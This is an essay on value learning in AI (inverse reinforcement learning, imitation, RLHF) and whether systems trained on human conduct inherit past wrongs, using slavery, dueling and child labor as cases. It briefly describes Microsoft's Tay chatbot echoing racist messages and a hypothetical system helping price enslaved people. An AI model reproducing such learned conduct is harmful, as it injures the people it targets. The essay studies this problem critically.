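# What AI Systems That Learn Values from Human Behavior Inherit from Past Moral Wrongs

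## How machines learn values from human conduct

Value learning is any method by which a machine acquires its goals or standards from human data instead of a handwritten specification. It is appealing because nobody knows how to write that specification. A designer who tries must first choose a moral theory and, as Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) point out in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, must then rely either on personal beliefs, which may be mistaken, or on public principles, which are hard to find. Learning from people seems to avoid the need to choose a theory, because people act, write and judge by standards they could never fully state, and a machine can extract those standards from examples. But people have also bought and sold one another, fought duels over insults and sent small children to work in mills, often enough for a machine to learn from that conduct too.

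Suppose that engineers around 1800 build a system that learns values from human behavior, and train it on the plantation ledgers, wills, ship insurance policies, court judgments, newspapers and letters of their day. Much of this material shows people treating other people as property, calmly and at great expense. The finished system helps a planter price a family for auction as readily as it helps a baker order flour. The engineers test it, find that it meets their own expectations, and declare the work done. Have they aligned it successfully?

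Alignment usually means making an AI system act in accordance with human values. Under this definition, a system that learned its values from people in 1800 could be judged a success or a failure. If the goal was to match the values people acted on at the time, its engineers succeeded. If the goal was for the system to do what it ought to do, they failed terribly, and no test they were likely to think of would have revealed the failure. *convergence of human and ai values*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, presents nearly the same case and raises the question of how anyone who calls the system a failure can be certain that the present has no comparable practices. The essay suggests aligning AI with what is actually right. This is difficult because a machine has no direct access to what is right. It has data about people, which can be used in three main ways.

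### Conduct, copying and ratings

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a goal from conduct. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule that scores each outcome or action by how good it is, and the machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In IRL, the machine receives demonstrations, which are recorded pieces of human conduct, and searches for the reward function that would best explain them. For example, a driver who regularly takes the longer road around a town centre evidently cares about something besides distance, perhaps traffic lights or narrow streets, and IRL can infer such preferences without asking the driver. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applied IRL worldwide, to hundreds of millions of road states and recorded trips, and improved the quality of the suggested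 routes by 16 to 24 percent. Route planning suits IRL partly because drivers mostly know what they want from a road and their preferences have little moral significance.

Inverse reinforcement learning has an obvious flaw as a way to build a helpful machine, because the machine may adopt a person's desires as its own instead of helping to satisfy them. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a household robot that watches its owner every morning and infers that the owner wants coffee. The robot should not end up wanting coffee itself. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) fixes this by treating the situation as a two-player game. Both players are scored by the human's reward function, which only the human knows, so the robot has reason to learn it and the human has reason to teach it. The robot then works for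 the human, but the human's values still determine the goal, so a robot that learned this way in a slaveholding planter's house would help the planter get what he wanted.

In imitation learning, the machine learns to reproduce the conduct or text in its data without inferring people's goals. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a robotic wheelchair that observed pedestrians keeping to the right and did the same. They add that on a crowded New York street the same method might have produced a "demon wheelchair" that jostled its way through. Their other example differs mainly in the behavior that was imitated. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned conversation from Twitter users, received a stream of racist and misogynistic messages and began to answer in kind, so Microsoft shut it down.

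Language models begin by imitating human writing on a very large scale. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a model learns to predict each next word in an enormous body of text, much as a phone keyboard suggests the next word in a message. It is scored on how well it predicts what the writer wrote, regardless of whether the writer was right. A model trained on the newspapers of 1800 would learn to continue an advertisement for a runaway slave as fluently as a notice of a ship's arrival.

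Developers then usually refine the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings of the model's answers. For example, a user asks a chatbot for a polite letter to a landlord, the chatbot drafts two, and a rater marks the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to train a reward function that predicts the raters' choices, then train the chatbot to write answers that score well on it. Ratings are closer than conduct to stated judgment, meaning what someone says is right, wrong, better or worse. A rater who cheats at cards may still mark down an answer that recommends cheating.

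But raters' judgments reflect the time they live in. *ProgressGym* (2024), a project that trains and tests models on historical text, objects to RLHF because the ratings carry the biases and "moral blindspots" of the people who give them. Raters hired in 1800 in Bristol or Charleston, both ports that had grown rich on slavery, would presumably have approved a planter's price list for enslaved people. Adding up more opinions doesn't help much either. Kim and colleagues point out that Pennsylvania's constitutional convention of 1837 voted 77 to 45 to deny black men the vote.

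Hand-written rules would not have kept the engineers from building in the wrongs of their time either. Some developers today use Constitutional AI, which *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2025) describes as encoding principles as textual constraints. The United States Constitution, the most famous constitution in 1800, required the return of people who had escaped from bondage. With value learning, such a wrong can enter the machine without anyone writing it down or deciding to include it.

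### What people do, what they would endorse, and what is right

"Human values" can mean several things, and the 1800 case is confusing partly because it mixes them. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six possible targets for an AI system, ranging from literal instructions to moral values. Three matter here: what people do, from which economists infer "revealed preferences"; what people would endorse if they had adequate information and thought carefully; and what is right.

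People's conduct differs from what they endorse whenever they act against their own better judgment or fail at what they are trying to do. In Russell's example, one player usually loses a game of chess, but not on purpose, and a machine that took the loser's moves at face value would infer that the player wanted to lose. Moral cases are as common. Kim and colleagues cite research in which most people cheat by a small but significant amount. They argue that a machine built to share our observed values would defeat its own purpose, because people do not want to have all the values they observe in one another. Similarly, a man may accept a duel even though he believes dueling is wicked.

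Conduct is an especially poor guide to what people want when they have little freedom. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people who have known mostly misfortune may come to accept deprivation and want less than others would. In a cruder case, a system that took an enslaved field hand's steady work at face value would infer a preference for field work, though the work is better evidence of the overseer's coercion.

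There is also a gap between what people endorse and what is right, and closing the earlier gap does not close this one. A planter might understand the slave trade fully, consider it calmly and approve of it. Gabriel discusses designing a machine to do what people would want if they were rational and informed. This would correct the preferences of a planter who is mistaken about the facts, but it may not change those of one who knows them, because on David Hume's view full information and good reasoning about means are compatible with any end, including harm to others. Immanuel Kant and Derek Parfit held that reason also helps determine which ends are worth having. If they were right, a fully rational planter could not endorse slavery, and the gap would narrow or vanish. Gabriel thinks this richer idea of rationality is too contested to build on, and that even its supporters disagree about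 which ends it requires.

Whole societies, like individual planters, can be in moral error. Gabriel and Ghazavi raise this possibility in a footnote, asking what to say about the design of technology in such a society. They point to the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who studies which institutions and social practices make such errors less likely. They also concede that talk of moral error assumes a view of ethics on which error is possible.

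That concession matters for the phrase "later judged wrong". Moral realists hold that some things are right or wrong whatever anybody thinks, so everyone with a say in 1800 could have endorsed slavery and been mistaken. Anti-realists deny that there are such facts for moral judgments to match. They can still describe a gap, for example between what people endorsed then and what people endorse now, or between what slaveholders believed and what they would have believed with better information and less money at stake. Gabriel thinks the dispute has limited practical importance, because engineers can only align a machine with somebody's beliefs about value. This seems true, but in the 1800 case it matters whose beliefs they use. Gabriel also says that oppressive practices may call for constraints on technology even where a society widely supports those practices. Whoever writes the constraints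 then needs a standard other than that society's consensus.

### The argument from past wrongs

With these distinctions in place, the worry about the machine of 1800 becomes an argument with three premises.

1. Some methods of value learning treat widespread conduct as evidence of value.
2. Some widespread conduct was gravely wrong.
3. Nothing in these methods marks which conduct that was.

Therefore these methods can inherit the wrong.

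*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) rejects the rule that machines ought to reflect observed human preferences and values, because people regularly behave badly and some societies have "generally practiced and condoned" slavery. The paper also addresses the reply that trainers could keep bad conduct out of the training data. They can, but the machine's norms then come from the trainers' own principles rather than from observation. Trainers in 1800 who accepted slavery would have removed records of theft but kept records of slave auctions.

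Kim and colleagues identify a "naturalistic fallacy", the attempt to derive a conclusion about what ought to be from premises that only report what is. Their logic is sound, but the argument doesn't require so strong an objection. A system that learns values from conduct can treat it as evidence of what is right, as a doctor treats a thermometer reading as evidence of fever, without deducing anything from it. That evidence might be fairly reliable in a society where people mostly behaved well. The historical cases undermine this approach more specifically because they show that conduct was misleading evidence on a question of the first importance for centuries, while appearing normal throughout.

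*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) gives reason to doubt that a sharper analysis of the readings could have exposed the failure. To infer values from conduct, a machine must separate what a person wants from how the person turns wants into actions, and it can't do this properly without "normative assumptions" that no observation can supply. (The discussion of what IRL can infer covers the mathematics.) Spizzirri similarly argues that the same choice might express a deep ethical commitment, a whim, social conformity or a misunderstanding, and that more data of the same kind would not show which.

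Premise 3 is weaker if the data includes everyone. Enslaved people ran away and rebelled, and a system that gave their conduct the same weight as their owners' would have had strong evidence against slavery. Russell's stated aim is for a machine to maximize the realization of human values, which excludes nobody. Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* quotes him as saying that nobody he knows in the field plans to install a single universal set of values. So the imagined engineers of 1800 could have built something better with the same tools, but only if they had first decided that an enslaved person's wishes counted as much as a planter's. The prevailing conduct of 1800 supported the opposite view. Gabriel says of these methods in general that someone still has to choose whose behavior to include.

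Most proposals for avoiding the argument's conclusion deny one of its premises. The following three deny premise 1. Russell recommends better psychological models of people, which would count conduct only after correcting it for weakness and error. The other two replace conduct with endorsement. One uses reflective equilibrium, the state that people reach when they have adjusted their judgments, principles and background beliefs until they fit together. The other is "coherent extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to align AI with what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more the people they wished to be.

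Premise 3 faces several challenges. Russell suggests filtering out evil conduct with a test modelled on Kant's categorical imperative. The test would reject any reward function that gives no weight to other people's well-being, because if everyone had such a function, nobody would obtain much reward. It probably would not have rejected the reward function of a planter who cared about his neighbors and excluded only the people he owned. Kim and colleagues would supply the missing sign of wrongdoing by adding ethical principles that they justify independently of observation. Experiments with vintage language models, which learn only from text written before a chosen date, bear on whether old writing already contains such a sign, since the dissenters of the period wrote too. *ProgressGym* proposes that machines find it by learning how moral beliefs have improved over time, partly to prevent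 value lock-in, the lasting entrenchment of one period's values. Almost nobody disputes Premise 2 as applied to slavery, but anti-realists dispute the realist reading of it, on which slavery was wrong before anyone judged it so.

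## Why people dueled and sent children to work without approving of it

Conduct is good evidence of what people approve of only if they could have acted otherwise without serious hardship. Many of the people who took part in dueling and child labor could not. Gentlemen fought duels they thought sinful because refusing could end a career, and parents sent children to the mill because the family could not eat without the wages. Other duelists and parents approved wholeheartedly, but an observer would have seen the same conduct from both groups.

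### Hamilton's reasons

On July 11, 1804, U.S. Vice President Aaron Burr shot former Treasury Secretary Alexander Hamilton in a duel at Weehawken, New Jersey. Hamilton died the next day. He left a statement of his motives, published in *The Works of Alexander Hamilton* (1904), which begins with his reasons for avoiding the duel. He wrote that his religious and moral principles were "strongly opposed to the practice of duelling", that his wife and children needed him, and that his creditors would lose money if his death forced a sale of his property. He also wrote that he bore Burr no ill will apart from politics, and that he expected to "hazard much" and gain nothing. His son Philip had been mortally wounded in a duel in 1801, according to the Library of America.

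Burr had demanded that Hamilton disavow his insulting remarks in general terms. Hamilton had made many such remarks, believed most of them, and thought he could not honestly take them back. That explains why he would not apologize, but he could also have refused to duel. He said he accepted the challenge because he expected to be needed in future political crises, and his ability to help "would probably be inseparable from a conformity with public prejudice in this particular". He obeyed a rule he called a prejudice because the men who believed in it would decide whether to follow him.

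Hamilton also tried to satisfy both his conscience and public opinion by resolving to throw away his first shot, and perhaps his second. He told his wife, Eliza, that his scruples as a Christian had led him to risk his own life rather than take another's. Inverse reinforcement learning uses records of conduct alone, and such a record would show only that he accepted the challenge.

However, Hamilton was acting partly on his own beliefs. In another farewell letter, he told Eliza that he could have avoided the duel only by sacrifices that would have made him "unworthy of your esteem". He seems to have cared about honor for its own sake as well as for his career, even though he rejected dueling as a way to defend it.

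*Elements of moral philosophy*, a textbook that discusses the duel at length, still condemns Hamilton for sacrificing his principles, his family and his creditors "at the shrine of public prejudice". It notes that many men of equal standing had refused to duel, and that eminent men were best placed to end the practice because humbler men copied them. The criticism is fair but incomplete. Hamilton wrote that the duel was "impossible" to avoid, but he could have refused. He would have lost his political future, a serious loss that other people had accepted.

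### The price of refusing

If a gentleman refused a challenge, his challenger could "post" him, or publicly declare him a coward. *Lethality and deterrence in affairs of honor* (Ahn, Shea and Sandford, 2023) examines dueling in the American South before the Civil War and identifies 56 US senators who took part in at least one affair of honor, about a fifth of all senators from states that tolerated dueling. An 1859 article in Harper's Weekly remarked that in many states a politician who would not fight could not win votes.

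Men who disapproved of dueling still fought because they expected others to despise them for refusing. Suppose that a gentleman would count it as a loss of 100 if everyone he dealt with despised him for refusing, and as a loss of 50 if half of them did. He counts his own death as a loss of 560. A writer in 1836, whom Ahn and colleagues cite, put the chance of dying in a duel at one in 14, so he counts the risk as a loss of 40. Guilt adds 10, for a total of 50, so he will fight whenever he expects more than half of his peers to despise him for refusing. If a preacher doubles his guilt, that threshold rises only to 60 percent. If he expects nine in ten to despise him, he will still fight, but he will feel guiltier about it.

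Every man in the neighborhood could reason this way without thinking dueling is right. Each man who fights also makes refusal look stranger, which keeps the penalty for refusing high for the next man.

Economists disagree about why such a dangerous practice lasted. Allen and Reed (2006), in *The Duel of Honor*, argue that willingness to fight showed patrons which men they could trust, because only men who had invested in their social connections would risk their lives to keep them. Kingston and Wright (2010), in *The Deadliest of Games*, think men fought to protect their personal credit in places where getting a loan depended on a borrower's reputation. Ahn and colleagues found little support for either view in the South. They found no duel that led to a patronage appointment, and in their newspaper reports from the early 1860s, only about 6 percent of the duels with a known cause concerned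 money, while just over a third concerned politics.

Ahn and colleagues explain dueling as a restraint on slander. In their model, two rivals compete for public esteem and each decides how much to libel the other. Either may then issue a challenge, and a duel wipes out part of the damage the libel has done to both. Fear of a challenge keeps the libel down, unless duels are so deadly that nobody will issue a challenge or so safe that nobody fears one. They think this is why gentlemen kept using inaccurate smoothbore pistols when better guns were available. Of 41 senators who came under fire in a duel, three died.

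The model fits the evidence reasonably well, but it assumes that refusing a duel was ruinous and doesn't explain how it became so. It also makes the moral question harder, because if the threat of a duel did keep politicians civil, a man might have thought dueling wicked and still been glad to live among people who feared a challenge.

### How dueling ended in Britain

Dueling was illegal for most of its history, and churchmen condemned it from early on. A lecture text published by the Cosmos Club (2023) cites the Council of Trent, which in 1563 blamed the custom on "the contrivance of the devil". British gentlemen kept dueling for almost three hundred years after that. According to Historia, they then stopped within little more than two decades, and Britain became the first country to eradicate the duel.

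As late as 1829, the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, fought a duel with the Earl of Winchilsea over a bill to relieve Catholics of legal restrictions. Neither man was hurt, and cartoonists mocked the duel. In 1844 the army revised its Articles of War to threaten duelists with dismissal and to declare that an honorable man could offer or accept an apology. The second provision addressed the dishonor a man risked by refusing to duel. The last fatal duel in England took place in 1852, between two French exiles.

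The Victorian Web attributes the end of dueling more to public pressure than to the law. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues in *The Honor Code* (2010) that the moral case against dueling was old and familiar, and that what changed was the idea of honor. Merchants, lawyers and doctors had begun to fight duels, so dueling no longer marked a man as an aristocrat. Appiah writes of the duel's "increasing vulgarity" and credits ridicule more than morality for ending it. In an interview with Big Think, he described how defending one's honor with pistols went from obligatory to ridiculous.

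A reviewer in The New York Review of Books accepted that changes in social class mattered but was not persuaded that moral argument was so ineffective. Masterson (2017), in *Dueling, Conflicting Masculinities, and the Victorian Gentleman*, doubts that there was a single consensus against dueling. Middle-class campaigners wanted self-restraint and obedience to the law. According to a claim made at the time, some aristocrats preferred to leave the duel to "ridicule and shopboys" rather than let it make their inferiors their equals. The two groups opposed dueling for very different reasons.

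In the United States, dueling died out at different times in different regions. It virtually disappeared from most of the North after Burr killed Hamilton, which ruined Burr's reputation there, though people in Nashville treated him as a minor hero. In the South, dueling lasted until shortly after the Civil War, and Ahn and colleagues attribute its end there to stronger courts and government. In *Going postal*, Jensen and Ramey (2020) used the spread of federal post offices to measure the government's reach across the states, and found fewer duels where there were more post offices. Post offices also brought newspapers and trade, so the cause may be broader than government.

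If Appiah is even half right, the end of dueling is poor evidence that people had come to see it as wrong. Many had thought it wrong all along. What fell was the cost of acting on that opinion, partly because of snobbery. (Appiah's wider theory belongs with the discussion of moral progress.)

### Children at work

Child labor involved far more people. The 1851 census of England and Wales recorded an occupation for about 37 percent of boys and 20 percent of girls aged ten to fourteen. The US census of 1900 counted about 1.75 million workers aged ten to fifteen, or about 18 percent of that age group. Roughly six in ten of these workers were on farms. Both counts probably missed many children who helped their parents at home or worked for part of the year.

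Some parents hated sending their children to work. In 1832 Samuel Coulson, a father of mill girls, told a House of Commons committee that in the busy season his daughters left for the mill at three in the morning and finished at ten at night or later. Their parents had to shake them awake, and often wept while giving them what little food there was. For these hours each girl earned a few pence a week more than her usual three shillings. The committee asked about exhaustion and beatings, but Coulson's answers also described a family that needed the extra money.

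In 1833 Parliament barred children under nine from most textile mills and limited the hours of older ones. Reformers often blamed the greed of parents as well as mill owners. The economic historian Jane Humphries studied more than six hundred autobiographies of British working men and found that, at the height of industrialization, boys typically started work at about ten. Those who had lost a father tended to start earlier, which suggests that mothers sent them to work because the death had left the family poorer, rather than out of greed.

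### An economy with two outcomes

The best-known economic model of child labor, from Basu and Van's *The Economics of Child Labor* (1998), assumes that parents send children to work reluctantly, out of concern for the household's survival and not out of selfishness. Under its "luxury axiom", a family sends its children to work only if its income from other sources is very low, so a child's leisure or schooling is a luxury that the poorest cannot afford. Under its "substitution axiom", children can do the same work as adults, though less of it. Together, these axioms imply that the same economy can settle into a state with child labor or one without it.

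Imagine a town of 100 families, each with one parent and one child, and each needing 10 a week to survive. A child does three-eighths as much work as an adult. If all the children work, labor is plentiful, and an adult earns 8 a week and a child 3. A family can't survive on 8, so every parent sends the child to the mill and the family lives on 11, which keeps the adult wage at 8.

Now suppose that all the children leave the mill. Labor becomes scarce, and employers bid the adult wage up to 11. Each family can live on that, so no parent wants to send a child back. This state also sustains itself. The parents love their children as much as before, and each family still has an income of 11. The only difference is that the children are at home or in school.

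No single family can move the town from the bad state to the good one. A mother who keeps her child at home while the others work still earns 8, and the family goes hungry. A ban on child labor could move the town by withdrawing all the children at once, and afterwards no parent would want to break it. But a ban would do harm if the adult wage without child workers rose only to 9. Every family's income would then fall from 11 to 9, below what it needs to survive, and parents would have good reason to break the law.

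Employers lose when the children leave. They still pay out 1,100 a week, but they get the work of only 100 adults instead of 137.5. Later critics of the model noticed that the bad state therefore depends on who owns the mills. If the workers shared the profits equally, the extra money could raise every family's income above 10, and the children could stay at home.

Humphries's fatherless boys fit this account of parents, and so does more recent evidence from Vietnam, where child labor fell sharply in the 1990s in families that rose out of poverty. The history of child labor laws gives less support to the idea that a ban can help. Carolyn Moehling, an economic historian, compared children just above and just below the legal working age in American states with and without such laws, and concluded that the laws contributed little to the decline in child labor between 1880 and 1910. Rising incomes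 and changing technology may have contributed more. These findings are compatible with the luxury axiom, but they give no sign that legislation moved the country from one stable state to the other.

In some poor countries, children in families with more land work more than children in families with less, a finding known as the "wealth paradox." *The Luxury Axiom, the Wealth Paradox, and Child Labor* (Fan, 2011) offers a model that accounts for the paradox while keeping both of the original axioms. One simple explanation is that a family with land has work for its children, while a landless family may find no one to hire them. Since most of the working children in the 1900 census worked on farms, poverty alone may explain less of American child labor than the example of the mills suggests.

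Some parents approved. Daniel Defoe, touring the cloth districts in the 1720s, was delighted to find children of four and five earning their living, and many parents then and later thought idleness was a greater danger than work. In 1909 the cotton unions of Lancashire asked their members whether the minimum age for half-time mill work should rise from twelve to thirteen, and a large majority voted no. These were among the better-paid working families in Britain, and many of the voters had been half-timers themselves. Basu and Van's model leaves out such parents because it assumes that parents are reluctant to send their children to work. It shows that child labor can occur without parents' approval, but it doesn't show that parents did not approve.

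The model also assumes that a family has a single set of preferences. Parents decided whether their children worked, so even a complete record of families' choices would leave out what the children wanted.

### Opinions that people hide or misjudge

Duelists and poor parents acted against their own judgment under pressures they understood well. People may also go along with a practice because they are wrong about what others believe. In what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately reject a norm but think most of the others accept it. Each person then conforms, and the others take this as proof that the person accepts the norm.

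In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran studies a related habit, preference falsification, or misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. People can do this without being mistaken about what others think. A courtier who praises a foolish king may know that the other courtiers are lying too. But widespread falsification tends to produce pluralistic ignorance, because it hides what people privately think.

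In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott brought about 500 young married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, together in groups and asked each man privately whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. Some 87 percent said yes, but about three-quarters of the men underestimated how many of the others had. The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure for their group and offered everyone a choice between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. Of the men who had heard the figure, 32 percent chose the service, compared with 23 percent of those who had not. Several months later, 16 percent of the wives in the informed group had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent in the other group.

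An indirect questioning method that concealed each man's answer also found a large majority in favor, which makes it less likely that the men simply said what they thought foreign academics wanted to hear. The later job applications are also hard to explain as politeness. But the increase in wives actually working outside the home was small and not statistically significant, so the norm, though weaker than people believed, may not have been the only obstacle.

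The same news probably would not have stopped Hamilton from dueling. He addressed part of the statement to readers who, "with me", abhorred dueling, so he already knew that others shared his view. His difficulty was with the men who did not abhor it, or who would have acted as if they did not. Knowing its neighbors' opinions would have helped a poor mill family even less, because the family needed money.

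Kuran's work helps explain why a practice that has lasted for centuries can collapse in a few years. In one of his examples, ten people privately dislike a regime, and each will oppose it openly once enough of the others have. One will act alone, two will act once 20 percent of the group has, and the rest need 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 percent. Only the first person protests, because one in ten is not enough for anybody else. If one of the two people who need 20 percent becomes slightly bolder and will act at 10, that person joins, which brings in the next at 20 percent, then the next at 30, until nine of the ten are in open opposition. A small change in one person's willingness to protest has made it look as if the whole society changed its mind. The speed with which Britain gave up dueling would fit this pattern, although nobody at the time measured how many men were waiting for others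 to refuse first.

### Telling reluctance from excuse

After a practice falls into disgrace, people who took part in it have a motive to remember that they always disliked it. Historians therefore give more weight to reluctance recorded at the time, especially in private or to the writer's own disadvantage. They also check it against other witnesses' accounts and against what people did once the pressure to take part eased.

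Hamilton died within two days of the date usually given for his statement, so he cannot have written it as a later excuse, but he could have written it as an excuse in advance. The manuscript is undated. The New-York Historical Society catalogs it under July 10, 1804, with a question mark, and the Library of Congress (2016) dates the two farewell letters to July 4 and July 10. Hamilton meant the public to read the statement if he died, and asked in it that "the world will do me the justice" of thinking well of his motives. Better evidence of those motives comes from a newspaper of August 1804 in the DigitalNC collection. It reports that at least ten days earlier Hamilton had told a "Mr. P.", presumably his second, Nathaniel Pendleton, that he might not return Burr's first fire, and that Mr. P. argued against it. Hamilton would not have needed to take that risk just to look reluctant, though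 the seconds later disagreed about who had fired first.

Hamilton had, however, used the threat of dueling for years. He served as a second in a duel in 1778, and the historian Joanne Freeman counts ten affairs of honor before his duel with Burr in which he was a principal, all settled without a shot. His objection to killing may have been sincere but developed late.

The evidence about parents has similar weaknesses. Coulson spoke at the time and gave exact hours and wages, but Michael Sadler, who chaired the committee, was campaigning for a shorter working day and chose witnesses who would help. Humphries's autobiographers often wrote decades later, and might well have preferred to remember their mothers as reluctant. The link between a father's death and an early start at work is more reliable, because it does not depend on what people said they felt. The Lancashire ballot is good evidence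 of approval, much as private reluctance is good evidence of disapproval, because the unions asked while the practice was still going on and the answer affected the voters' own children.

Approval of a practice is also credible when someone expresses it after the practice has ended. Ahn and colleagues quote Charles Gibson, who judged, years after the Southern dueling code had disappeared, that some of the lives lost to it had been "well spent". Gibson expected the younger generation to think him barbarous for this view, so there is little reason to doubt that he meant it.

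## What inverse reinforcement learning can infer from such conduct

An inverse reinforcement learning system applied to dueling gets only a record of who accepted challenges and who refused, plus its designers' assumptions about how people's desires lead to their actions. It does not have Hamilton's letters, which historians can read to learn what he thought of dueling. The system could still distinguish a liking for duels from a fear of disgrace, but only if the record included men who could refuse without disgrace and the assumptions were roughly right. The record alone cannot establish whether the assumptions are right.

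### From motives to conduct and back

IRL describes a person's situation as a Markov decision process, which has five ingredients:

- s is a state, such as having just received a challenge.
- a is an action, such as accepting or refusing.
- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. Refusing a challenge might lead to being posted as a coward with probability 0.9.
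- r(s, a) is the reward, a number for how good it is, by the person's own lights, to take action a in state s.
- γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 one step from now counts as 9 today.

A policy, written π(a | s), is the probability that the person takes action a in state s. The policy describes conduct, and the reward function describes motives. What connects them is Q(s, a), the total value of an action, which counts both its immediate reward and its consequences:

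Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s′) is the value of being in state s′ and choosing well from then on, and Σ sums over all the states that might come next. For a challenged man, r covers whatever is good or bad about fighting in itself, and the V terms cover what happens to him afterwards.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the problem as finding the reward function, given a policy assumed to be optimal. Many reward functions usually fit. For example, if every action earns zero reward, then every action is optimal. Ng and Russell therefore favored reward functions under which the observed policy outperformed the alternatives by the widest margin. This gave a definite answer, but there was no particular reason to think it was the person's real motive.

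By the 1970s, economists were working on similar problems. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economics and inverse reinforcement learning have arrived at much the same formulas. They also explain why it is useful to infer people's motives as well as predict their conduct. Denmark has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that its sales records reveal little about what people would buy under a low tax. A team of economists inferred buyers' preferences from their choices under the high tax, then used those preferences to simulate the effects of lower taxes. A reformer in 1800 would have faced the same problem in asking what gentlemen would do if they could refuse a duel without penalty.

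Real people do not always choose the best option, and men in the same position do not all choose alike. Later researchers therefore mostly assumed Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose better options more often but not always:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b))

P(a | s) is the probability of choosing action a, and exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The sum runs over every available action b, which makes the probabilities add up to one. β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks better options. When β is zero the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person almost always takes the best option. With two options, the rule becomes:

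ln [P(accept) / P(refuse)] = β [Q(accept) − Q(refuse)]

The natural logarithm, ln, undoes exp, so once someone has chosen β, the odds of accepting give the difference in value between accepting and refusing.

Computer scientists usually treat departures from the best option as noise. Economists more often assume that people choose the best option, but for reasons an observer can't see. For example, a man who surprises everyone by refusing a challenge may know that his wife is ill. Rawat and Rust show that both interpretations lead to the same formula.

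### One hundred challenged men

Suppose that in a strict town, where refusing a challenge means disgrace, 80 of 100 challenged men accept. (The numbers for both towns in this example are invented.) With β set to 1, accepting is worth ln(80/20) = ln 4, or about 1.39, more than refusing. A learner that doesn't account for the disgrace of refusing will attribute the whole 1.39 to dueling itself and infer that the town's men like to duel.

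Now suppose that in a tolerant town, where nobody thinks less of a man for refusing, 10 of 100 accept. Accepting is then worth ln(10/90), or about −2.20, compared with refusing. Only the duel itself is at stake there, so if the men of both towns want the same things, dueling is worth −2.20 to all of them. In the strict town, dueling and avoiding ostracism are together worth 1.39. Avoiding ostracism must therefore be worth about 3.58 (1.386 plus 2.197, before rounding), which means the men of the strict town dislike dueling but dislike ostracism more.

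A system that had learned the figure 1.39 from the strict town would predict 80 acceptances in the tolerant town, where there would be only 10. If it were designed to give people what they want, it might arrange duels for men who dreaded them.

More data from the strict town would not correct this, because that town's data give only one equation for two unknowns: the value of dueling plus the value of avoiding ostracism equals 1.39. The two values could be 1.39 and 0, −2.20 and 3.58, or −100 and 101.39. With 80,000 acceptances in 100,000 challenges, the learner could estimate the total more precisely but still could not determine how to divide it.

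Many societies would have supplied only the strict town's record, because a gentleman under the honor code faced much the same penalty for refusing a duel wherever he went. Clergymen could usually refuse without disgrace, but they presumably also thought worse of dueling than army officers did, so comparing the two groups would mix a difference in circumstances with a difference in values. Comparisons over time have the same weakness. British gentlemen fought far fewer duels in 1850 than in 1820, but a list of duels would not show whether they had come to dislike fighting or had stopped fearing the consequences of refusing.

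Experiments supply more trustworthy variation, though nobody ran one on duelists. In the Riyadh study of married men, researchers randomly chose which men heard the others' true opinions, so the two groups differed, on average, only in what they had been told. By the arithmetic used for the duelists, the rise in sign-ups from 23 to 32 percent means that hearing those opinions added ln(32/68) − ln(23/77), or about 0.45, to the value of signing up.

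A practice that everyone follows is harder still to interpret. In the imaginary mill town from the discussion of child labor, all 100 families send their children to work, so the odds are 100 to 0 and the inferred value of sending them is infinite. A practical learner would assume some limit on how large values can be. But the more completely poverty forces everyone into the same choice, the stronger the preference for that choice a learner using the Boltzmann rule will infer.

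The calculation also treats the hundred challenged men as identical, each accepting a challenge four times in five. If instead 80 of them would always fight and 20 never would, the figure of 1.39 would describe none of them.

### What a complete record leaves open

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly what conduct leaves undetermined, even for an observer with unlimited data. They supposed that the person chooses by a form of the Boltzmann rule and that the observer knows the policy, the discount factor, β and the consequences of every action. The observer can then assign any values at all to the states, and exactly one reward function will fit both those values and the conduct:

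r(s, a) = (1/β) ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Many different sets of rewards fit the same conduct because there are more rewards to find than independent numbers to infer them from. With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards. The action probabilities in each state must add up to one, so conduct supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each state.

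For a man in the strict town, leaving aside the risk of death, the formula reduces to:

r(accept) − r(refuse) = 1.39 − γ [V(good standing) − V(posted)]

If he does not care about his standing, the duel itself is worth 1.39 to him. If γ is 0.9 and good standing is worth 3.98 more to him than being posted, the duel itself is worth −2.20. His conduct is the same in both cases, so an observer cannot use it to separate his feelings about the duel from his feelings about the position it leaves him in.

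A machine that only has to copy or predict conduct in the society it learned from can ignore this gap, because every reward function that fits recommends the same conduct there. Those reward functions can recommend different conduct elsewhere. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) showed that none of the standard methods can guarantee the right policy in an environment where actions have different consequences, even if the method's model of the person is perfect. The machine sent from the strict town to the tolerant one faces this kind of change.

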